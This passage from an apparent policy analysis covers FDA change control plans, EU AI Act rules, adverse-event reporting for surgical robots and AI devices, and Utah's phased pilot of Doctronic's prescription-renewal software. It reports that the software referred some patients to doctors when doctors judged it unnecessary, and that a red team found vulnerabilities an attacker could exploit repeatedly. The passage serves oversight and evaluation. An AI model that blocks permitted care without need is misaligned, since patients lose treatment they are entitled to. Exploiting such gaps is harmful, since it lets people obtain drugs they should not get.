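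A comment by an FDA official supports this. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), a member of a hospital ethics board asked whether tests on people under a plan would need an investigational device exemption, the permission FDA requires for studies that pose a significant risk. Aneesh Deoras of FDA's cardiovascular office replied that it depended on the device, but that a change needing an exemption would probably be too significant for a plan. A trial of a robot that cuts bone without an approved plan would almost certainly pose a significant risk.

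The answer is only "probably" because no rule, including Section 515C, mentions autonomy, and FDA does not present its list of suitable changes as complete. A maker could argue that the approval screen is a minor step in the workflow, especially if surgeons nearly always press "accept".

### Improvement within a use

A PCCP is therefore a way to improve how a device performs a task it is already authorized to do. It is not a route to more autonomy, although it resembles one because each step and its pass mark are agreed in advance.

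A supporter of graduated approval might ask why a plan for future software changes couldn't also expand autonomy in stages. The plan could make the surgeon's approval optional after 5,000 operations if surgeons have altered fewer than 1% of the surgical plans and no patient has been harmed by a planning error. FDA would approve the test now and the result would come later, as with false alarms.

The difficulty is choosing the test. Specialists largely agree on how to measure whether a monitor misses emergencies, but nobody has agreed on a pass mark for removing a surgeon. The number of plans surgeons alter is a poor measure because it falls both when the software improves and when surgeons stop checking. A better test would measure how often surgeons caught serious errors and what would have happened if they had not. If the field developed such a test, the idea would be worth reconsidering,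 but section 515C would still require a robot cleared through 510(k) to remain equivalent to a predicate.

Autonomy can also increase without any change that the maker has to list. As the bone mill's image analysis improves, surgeons will have fewer reasons to alter its plans and may review them less carefully. The approval screen would then protect patients less. The maker could watch for this under the monitoring part of its own plan by recording how long surgeons spend on each review.

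### Updates without a person in charge

FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates itself, which is sometimes called continuous learning. But it warns that such updates have "an additional degree of complexity" and says it may help if makers limit how far the software can change. It also recommends that makers discuss automatic updates with FDA before submitting a plan. FDA says its guidance also applies to generative AI, but the guidance contains no specific recommendations for it.

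The caution seems right. Automatic updates lack a safeguard that manual ones have, which is that somebody at the company looks at the test results and can ask why a number seems odd. The software has to apply the pass marks by itself, using test data that must stay unseen and up to date while the model keeps learning. A surgical robot that learned from surgeons' corrections might also pick up one surgeon's bad habit and treat it as an improvement.

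Local updates, which adapt a device to one hospital or patient, cause a further problem for robots because testers can no longer pool results from many hospitals as trials of a single system. Such updates may still be worthwhile if patients differ a lot between hospitals, but the maker would need to test each version or show that the differences between versions stay within safe limits.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that, under the 2025 guidance, an authorised plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

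### How many makers have used plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, identified 794 devices with AI that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. FDA authorised the first of those 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues called the low use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers to wider use were still unidentified. Timing may explain part of the low use, because FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024 and makers had only a draft for most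 of the period. To add a plan to a device already on sale, a company also has to make a new submission and predict which changes it will want. Some may prefer to submit the occasional change in the ordinary way.

The published totals do not separate the 43 devices by type, so it is unclear whether any was a surgical robot. Intuitive's 2026 change to the da Vinci 5 menu went through an ordinary 510(k). In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the surgeons' society SAGES calls plans a critical component of AI regulation and expects them to prevent bottlenecks in surgical technology. There is not yet enough experience with plans to say whether they make surgery safer.

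Public information about the plans is also incomplete. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the public records listed the planned changes, 83% described a protocol and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. Among the devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used the labelling or instructions, but only 33% used a message in the device's interface and 30% contacted users directly. Revised instructions alone would be weak notice for a surgical robot, because a surgeon who has done 200 operations with it is unlikely to reread the manual before the next one and might not know that its behaviour has changed.

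### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it complies with the Act, after any "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes do not trigger a new assessment if the provider defined them during the first one and recorded them in the technical documentation.

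The exception in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is for systems that keep learning after they reach the market, the group that FDA approaches most carefully, but it comes with much less guidance than FDA provides. The Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. Its concept of a substantial modification also has no equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation, which handles changes mainly through notified bodies and quality systems. A robot's maker could therefore satisfy Article 43(4) and still have to persuade its notified body that the change is acceptable under the device rules.

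*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the American PCCP as the most developed model for filling this gap. In 2023, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles under which manufacturers should clearly define planned changes and be able to verify them.

The bone mill's maker would probably have no more success in Europe. It might list the removal of the surgeon's approval as a planned change and argue that this was not a substantial modification. But describing the change in the technical documentation would not exempt the robot from the Act's requirement for effective human oversight. Because these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, notified bodies have not decided how much detail they will demand.

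## Finding problems after a robot is on the market

Tests before sale are usually too small to reveal rare harms. None of the 115 patients in Think Surgical's knee study had the complications the company counted. But by the formula for a run of successes, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Regulators learn about rarer problems mainly from hospitals and manufacturers, once surgeons are using the robot on ordinary patients.

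### How a burn reaches the regulator

One da Vinci instrument is a pair of scissors that carries an electric current to seal blood vessels as it cuts. A plastic sleeve near the tip insulates it. If the sleeve tears, a spark can jump to nearby tissue, perhaps outside the camera's view. A burnt bowel may not leak until days later, when the patient is at home.

When the patient returns, the hospital has to decide whether the scissors may have contributed to the injury. If so, US rules require it to tell the maker about a serious injury, or both the maker and the FDA about a death, within 10 working days. The hospital does not have to report a torn sleeve that hurt nobody.

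The maker has wider duties and must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). It normally has 30 days to report, but only five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. It must report events caused by user error or poor design as well as those caused by broken parts. FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

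The maker also examines the instrument and looks for similar complaints. If it finds a fault, it may repair the device, change the instructions or take the device back. All of these can count as recalls, so a "recalled" robot may stay in the operating room and simply receive new software. A maker that acts to reduce a risk to health must tell FDA within 10 working days. FDA then grades the recall from Class I, for a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, down to Class III. (Device classes run the other way, with Class III the most dangerous.)

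After receiving complaints about burns from the scissors, Intuitive wrote to hospitals in October 2011 with advice on using the sleeves. It was required to report this to FDA as a correction but did not. FDA inspectors found the omission in 2013, and FDA sent Intuitive a warning letter that July, 21 months after the letter to hospitals.

### Fourteen years of reports

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, wrote software to pick out reports about robotic surgery from 2.9 million MAUDE records. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that time, so there were about six reports per 1,000 operations. Makers and distributors filed 98% of the reports.

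| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Operations switched to another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Sparks or damaged sleeves | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moving or switching unexpectedly, or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of the video image | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

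Some reports appear in more than one row, and another 5,092 describe problems outside these groups, such as damaged cables.

System errors injured few patients but forced the team to abandon the robot in 62% of the reported cases. Many of these errors were stops triggered by the robot's safety checks after a fault. Such a stop is safe only if somebody in the room can finish the operation another way, which will be harder to guarantee if surgeons spend less time operating by hand.

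The reports are much less informative about causes. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. The people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to staff mistakes, and gave no cause for almost a third. Of 410 injuries, 62% involved a malfunction.

In one chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error it could not recover from. The team had too little training in such faults, and the surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation ran very long, the gas that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Because several causes combined, it would be misleading to file this case under either "device failure" or "human error".

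Surgeons steered nearly all the robots in these reports, so the study is useful for judging how often instruments break but provides almost no evidence about autonomy.

### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × rate of events × share of events reported

MAUDE contains reports of adverse events but not the total number of operations. To estimate a rate, Alemzadeh and colleagues had to take that total from the manufacturer's annual reports and investor presentations. They still did not know what share of events had been reported.

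There is good evidence that MAUDE receives reports of only a small share of malfunctions. Hospitals that published their own records of robot failures found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, whereas MAUDE had reports for 0.46%. If the hospitals were typical, MAUDE captured about 15% of malfunctions (0.46 / 3), or between 11% and 24% allowing for the uncertainty in the hospitals' average. Part of the gap may be small faults that no rule requires anyone to report.

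The share of problems that get reported also changes over time. Reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while operations rose tenfold. But the maker changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and warnings from the FDA and the press drew attention to robots in early 2013. Reported injuries and deaths, which are harder to overlook, stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007. The robots probably did not become more dangerous, but we cannot be sure from these data.

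Comparisons between types of surgery are also hard to interpret, because MAUDE has no comparison group of patients who had surgery without a robot. Reported deaths were nine times as common in heart, chest, and head and neck operations as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (52 against 5.7 per 100,000), but heart operations are more dangerous with or without a robot.

Newer analyses have not solved these problems. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during the operation made up 56% of the events. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) counted 31 significant complications that reporters attributed to robotic staplers, but could not calculate a complication rate without knowing how often surgeons used them.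 A July 2026 legal review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still relied on Alemzadeh and colleagues, whose data stop in 2013, for the most comprehensive figures.

### Ordered studies, registries and identifiers

If reports raise a question that they cannot answer, FDA can order the maker to run a study. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows this for a Class II or III device in any of four situations:

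- Its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.
- FDA expects significant use in children.
- It stays in the body for more than a year.
- It supports or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility.

A surgical robot would normally qualify under the first of these. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and must begin the study within 15 months of the order. FDA can usually require up to three years of surveillance.

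This power is useful but slow. In January 2012, FDA ordered studies of mesh that surgeons implanted through the vagina to treat prolapse. It moved the mesh into Class III in 2016. In 2019, seven years after the orders, it told the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh for this purpose. Surgeons kept implanting it during much of that time.

A registry can provide an answer sooner because it already has the data. Hospitals send it a record of every operation of a certain type, so researchers know the number of operations as well as the number of failures. Joint registries in several countries follow patients for decades and record whether they need a second operation. They are good at finding implants that come loose but much worse at finding pain or a limp, unless they also ask patients about their symptoms.

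To link a result to a machine, researchers also need to know which machine was used. FDA requires most devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code for the maker and model that can also include a serial or lot number. This may not be enough for a robot, because its software can change while the code on its label stays the same. Two patients who had surgery with the same robot a month apart may have had different versions of its software.

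European rules require more of the maker. It must run a surveillance system for each device and write regular safety reports for every class above the lowest, yearly for the riskier classes. It has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. When it corrects a device already in use, it sends customers a field safety notice, which national regulators publish. European regulators still depend on somebody noticing the problem and connecting it with the device.

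### Robodoc in Germany

Doctors in Germany found it very hard to make that connection with Robodoc, the bone mill that later became the TSolution One. Its maker, Integrated Surgical Systems of California, first tried it on a patient in 1992, but FDA did not clear it until 2008. A trauma hospital in Frankfurt began using it in 1994. Over the next decade, surgeons in dozens of German hospitals used it to replace thousands of hips.

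The robot's main job was to mill a cavity in the thigh bone that closely matched the implant, and X-rays confirmed the fit. But some patients had pain or a limp that did not go away. Many of them blamed the robot, and some sued.

In a German trial published in *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* in 2003, Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to Robodoc or to surgery by hand.

| | Robodoc | By hand |
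|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Operations that surgeons had to finish by hand | 13 | not applicable |
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Hips that dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Second operations for dislocation or a severe limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

Patients treated with the robot had better-aligned implants and legs of more equal length. But in all of the second operations, surgeons found a torn tendon in the muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. The robot needed a clear path to the bone, so the damage may have happened when surgeons exposed the joint or when the cutter passed the muscle. Surgical technique probably mattered a lot. In a Japanese trial of 146 hips, which Nakamura and colleagues published in 2010, Robodoc patients had slightly better function after two and three years, but there was no significant difference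 after five.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a patient who had suffered nerve damage after a Robodoc operation in 1995. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may have unknown risks. But it rejected the claim because nerve damage was a known risk of hip replacement and the doctors had warned the patient about it.

By then, German hospitals had largely stopped using the robot, and its maker had ceased operations in 2005. A successor company bought the technology, and in August 2008 the FDA cleared Robodoc for hip replacement through the 510(k) process.

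Surveillance picked up the patients' complaints but did not establish whether they had a common cause. Reporting systems work best when a machine breaks, and here the machine had cut the bone as planned. A doctor who saw a well-fitting implant on an X-ray and a limping patient some months later had little reason to report a malfunction. Germany also had no national joint registry at the time. The difference in dislocations was found only nine years after the first German operation, in a trial with a comparison group and just 154 patients. MAUDE would have been little help, since makers generally do not have to report foreign injuries from devices they do not sell in the United States.

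This is a warning for anyone who wants to give a robot more autonomy because its record is clean. If Robodoc's makers had asked for less supervision in 1998, they could have pointed to four years of German use and excellent X-rays.

### Recalls of devices with AI

Surgical robots with learned autonomy have no such history yet, so the closest evidence comes from other medical devices that use AI. Most of those devices analyse scans or test results.

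Adverse event reports on these devices are sparse. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 devices, and more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five products. Most concerned a blood glucose meter and a system that identifies microbes. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Both deaths were reported by mistake, since the callers had told the company that the device was not involved.

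Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting categories do not suit AI. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and a robot's software begins to trace bones slightly less accurately on the new images. Nothing has broken, so surgeons may correct the plans without considering this a malfunction. This kind of gradual change, known as drift, could affect every patient at the hospital without anyone reporting it.

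Recalls are somewhat more informative. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Devices that combined software with hardware, as a surgical robot does, had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software alone. Hardware adds parts that can fail, so the higher rate does not show that the AI was at fault.

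In the same study, makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The link was much weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice, so anyone who relied on those public databases would have had no warning of the recalls. Some matching reports may exist under other names, but makers evidently find many faults through their own tests and complaint files.

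Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Recalls of AI devices therefore came sooner, but were not necessarily more common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share of AI devices with a recall at 5.8%, lower than for other 510(k) devices. Early recalls could be a good sign if makers of AI devices look harder for faults. But 109 of the 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and better testing before sale might have caught some of these.

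All such counts are approximate because the FDA has no product code for devices that use AI, as *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* points out. Researchers have to start from a list that the agency updates by hand at irregular intervals.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that FDA could issue time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the maker supplied confirming data. This would suit graduated approval well because the maker would have to show that the robot was safe. At present a robot stays on the market unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, which can take a long time, as Robodoc's history suggests. The need is considerable, since Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three of FDA's listed AI devices on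 outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

### Injuries during AI-guided sinus surgery

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI in surgery, which Tuoi Tre News ran under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Surgeons hold the instruments themselves, so TruDi is not a robot, but they rely on its software to avoid arteries and the brain.

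TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. By then, FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients by November 2025, most of them allegedly after TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued. One lawsuit alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

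Integra LifeSciences, which bought TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Acclarent, the Integra subsidiary that the patients are suing, denies their allegations. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many. This increase could have happened without any change in safety if hospitals used TruDi much more or reported problems more readily, and FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The number of operations before and after 2021 would help explain the increase, but the investigation does not include it.

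Even if TruDi did become less safe in 2021, the AI might not be the cause. Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument, and an error in position could also come from the tracking equipment or from poor alignment between the scan and the patient's head. To identify the cause, investigators would need to know which functions were on, which version of the software was running and what the screen showed at the moment of injury. FDA's reports often lack these details.

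The other cases in the investigation are similarly uncertain. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the others involved how data was displayed. Only Medtronic had access to the recordings, so nobody else can easily check its conclusion.

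### What an autonomous robot should record

An autonomous robot's own log could make investigations much easier. For a bone mill, a useful record would answer at least these questions.

| What to record | What investigators could find out |
|---|---|
| Whether the surgeon or the robot controlled each movement | Who made the harmful cut |
| The plan, and any changes the surgeon made | Whether the plan was wrong or the robot failed to follow it |
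| The software version and settings | Whether injuries began after an update |
| Every warning, stop and takeover, with the reason | Whether the surgeon noticed the problem and had time to act |
| The patient's condition at discharge and at later visits | Whether harm appeared after the patient went home |

The maker would have to collect these data for every operation, including the successful ones. Analysts would then have the total number of operations, which MAUDE lacks, and could calculate a separate rate for each software version.

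Analysts would still need data from a lot of operations. Suppose a serious injury occurs in 1 of every 1,000 operations and an update doubles the rate. Analysts would need about 9,000 operations with the new version to have about an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would expect nine injuries at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If hospitals reported only 15% of injuries, analysts would need about 60,000 operations. A maker that updated its software every three months might never collect enough data on one version.

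Takeovers are more common than injuries, so they can give an earlier warning. If surgeons took over from the robot in 4 of every 1,000 operations before an update and in 12 of every 1,000 afterwards, the maker should investigate without waiting for an injury. A fall in takeovers, like a fall in altered plans, may only mean that surgeons are watching less carefully. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of operations without takeovers for moments when the surgeon should have intervened.

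The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. The robot's log doesn't show whether a patient is limping six months later, so someone has to link it to hospital records or a registry. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. That minimum is long enough to investigate a severed ligament but far too short for an implant that loosens after five years.

Surgeons may also object that a lawyer could use such a log against them. They have a point, but without a log the surgeon may get the blame for something the robot did. A registry that let researchers use the data without naming the surgeon would partly address this objection. The robot's maker should not own the registry, because it has an interest in how people interpret the data.

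### FDA's work on measuring AI in use

FDA has been considering these questions but does not yet require much. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* describes draft guidance from January 2025 in which the agency advised makers to plan how they will monitor their AI's performance after sale. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive (2026) reported that FDA was reviewing the comments. For now, a maker's firmest monitoring commitments may be those in its predetermined change control plan, if it has one.

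In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked how hospitals and makers measure the performance of AI devices in use, whether they draw on device logs and patients' own reports, and what level of decline should trigger a closer look. It also asked how users' behaviour affects performance over time, which matters for any robot under human supervision. FDA acknowledged that many makers test AI mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how it will behave in a changing hospital.

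Industry groups replied that FDA should use its existing quality-system rules on complaints, feedback and defective products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, and a good manufacturer could monitor drift within those rules. But complaint handling may miss drift that nobody complains about.

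FDA (2026) returned to the subject of monitoring in August, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach and wants FDA to refine it. If FDA adopted this approach, independence would count as a source of risk in its own right, which it does not in an ordinary 510(k) review. However, the paper covers only generative AI and is a long way from becoming a rule.

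FDA may also have fewer people to do this work. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main testing unit were laid off or left in early 2025. MedTech Dive reported that the agency later reinstated some of the employees it had cut. A government spokesman said FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

Hospitals may therefore have to do much of the monitoring themselves. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reported in November that ECRI, a non-profit, was looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after they go into use. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to work out how they would notice a failure and who would have the power to switch a device off. For a surgical robot, that person would need the authority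 to cancel that day's operations, possibly on the evidence of a few unexplained takeovers.

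## Utah's staged approval of an AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has tried making a medical AI's independence depend on a reviewed record, which no regulator of surgical robots does. In October 2025, the state agreed to let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors would check every renewal at first, and fewer as the record grew. The software is a single-purpose AI agent that questions the patient, consults a pharmacy database and then either authorises the medicine or refers the patient to a doctor.

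### The rules Utah set aside

In Utah, normally only a licensed professional can authorise a prescription renewal. In 2024, the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular state rules while a company tests an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The agency that regulates the activity, in this case the state's Division of Professional Licensing, must also agree to each suspension.

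The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it, on 23 and 24 October 2025. For 12 months, the division would not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice, or discipline the doctor named on a renewal for relying on the software. Patients kept their right to sue, and the office could end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. Accounts that date the pilot from January 2026 use the date of the public announcement, 6 January.

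### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Doctronic runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks whether the medicine still works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
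4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

The software may not start a new medicine or change a dose. It must refer patients to a doctor if their information conflicts or they may have a complication, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. For Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried the service with a prescription that would normally qualify. The reporter had recently refilled it and did not need more. The software refused the request and passed the reporter to a doctor by video.

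The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes all injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids. The office later removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, for headaches, which would leave 190. Some news reports gave the total as 191, and officials usually say about 190.

### Three phases of review

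| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

These phases come from the signed agreement, but press accounts describe them differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* described 250 supervised refills, then a check of 10% of cases, then random sampling. That description makes the second phase look much weaker than it is, because the agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients.

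Axios reported that the 250-prescription threshold applied to each class of drug. The original agreement has no such rule, but the state has since adopted one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to Phase 2 separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

This improves on the old rule, under which a group that made up 4% of renewals would have had only about ten reviews before doctors stopped checking in advance. Ten reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Much still depends on how the state draws the groups. The drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. If the state uses these classes, doctors could stop checking the two more dangerous drugs in advance after reviewing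 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin.

The agreement also has no numerical pass marks. Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the software, but the published terms do not specify how much agreement is enough. The office therefore has to decide what is enough after seeing the results. FDA tries to prevent this in its change control plans by asking for pass marks in advance.

### What the reviews could prove

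Suppose doctors found no errors in the first 250 cases. By the same formula as for a run of successful operations, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If doctors also found none in the next 1,000 cases, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. In Phase 2, however, the patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a doctor finds a mistake.

Phase 3 works differently because doctors would never see most decisions. If they review a random 10% of renewals, each occurrence of an error has a 90% chance of escaping review. An error that happens *k* times therefore comes up for review at least once with probability:

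1 − 0.9^*k*

| Times the error happens | Chance that a doctor reviews at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

At the 5% sampling rate that the agreement also allows, the error would have to occur 45 times for doctors to have a 90% chance of reviewing at least one case. Even at the higher rate, if the error affected one renewal in 1,000, Doctronic would have processed well over 20,000 renewals before doctors had that chance.

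Both calculations assume that errors are independent, that the cases reviewed are typical of later ones, and that the doctor recognises the error. If doctors spotted only half of the errors they reviewed, a 10% sample would work like a 5% sample. The last assumption is doubtful here because the doctor relies on information the software collected. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention it, the case would look fine to the doctor. A better audit would have some doctors call the patient and take the history again.

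### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Converted to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
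| – first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| – neither of two doctors approved | 22 |
| Software referred the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor considered the referral too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor approved 91% of the renewals the software recommended, and at least one of two doctors approved 97%. The higher figure is biased in the software's favour, because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. Had they also rechecked the approvals, they would probably have objected to some of them. Even by the higher figure, doctors withheld approval from 3% of the recommended renewals, so the record is far from the clean run of 250 in the calculation above.

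A disagreement is not necessarily an error, though. Often the doctor wanted a recent laboratory result that another doctor might not have asked for. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible, since software can't be expected to agree with doctors more often than they agree among themselves. But it only measures agreement, so if doctors often renew a drug they should have stopped, software that makes the same mistake would still score well.

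Safety reports were also reassuring, but they covered a period when doctors approved every renewal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious incidents, according to its page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it had analysed as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

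According to the same page, an outside "red team", testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. That answer is reasonable for honest patients, but it does not cover someone trying to obtain a drug dishonestly. The sampling figures offer no protection either, because an attacker looks for the rare case that fails and then repeats it.

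Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how many referrals were too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Retuning would make the earlier reviews less relevant, but the agreement has no rule for restarting the review count after a retuning.

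### The doctors object

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right and the drug is still working. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years.

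The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. These points were good reasons not to stop Phase 1, but they did not show that the later phases would be safe, which matters most for the board's argument.

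In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals in the later phases until there was independently validated evidence that they were safe and effective. It argued that agreement rates alone were not enough and that an evaluation should also look for missed problems and wrongly refused refills.

Evidence from before the launch was limited. Doctronic offered a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its software's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary by the health law professor Michelle Mello, also criticised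 the lack of plans for independent evaluation or publication. The state has since published results and begun an outside evaluation.

Mello raised another problem that is harder to fix. When a prescription runs out, doctors use the renewal to see the patient and check for other illnesses. A patient who renews online may miss that visit, and reviewing the renewal would not reveal what the doctor might have found. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

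### What the software cannot see

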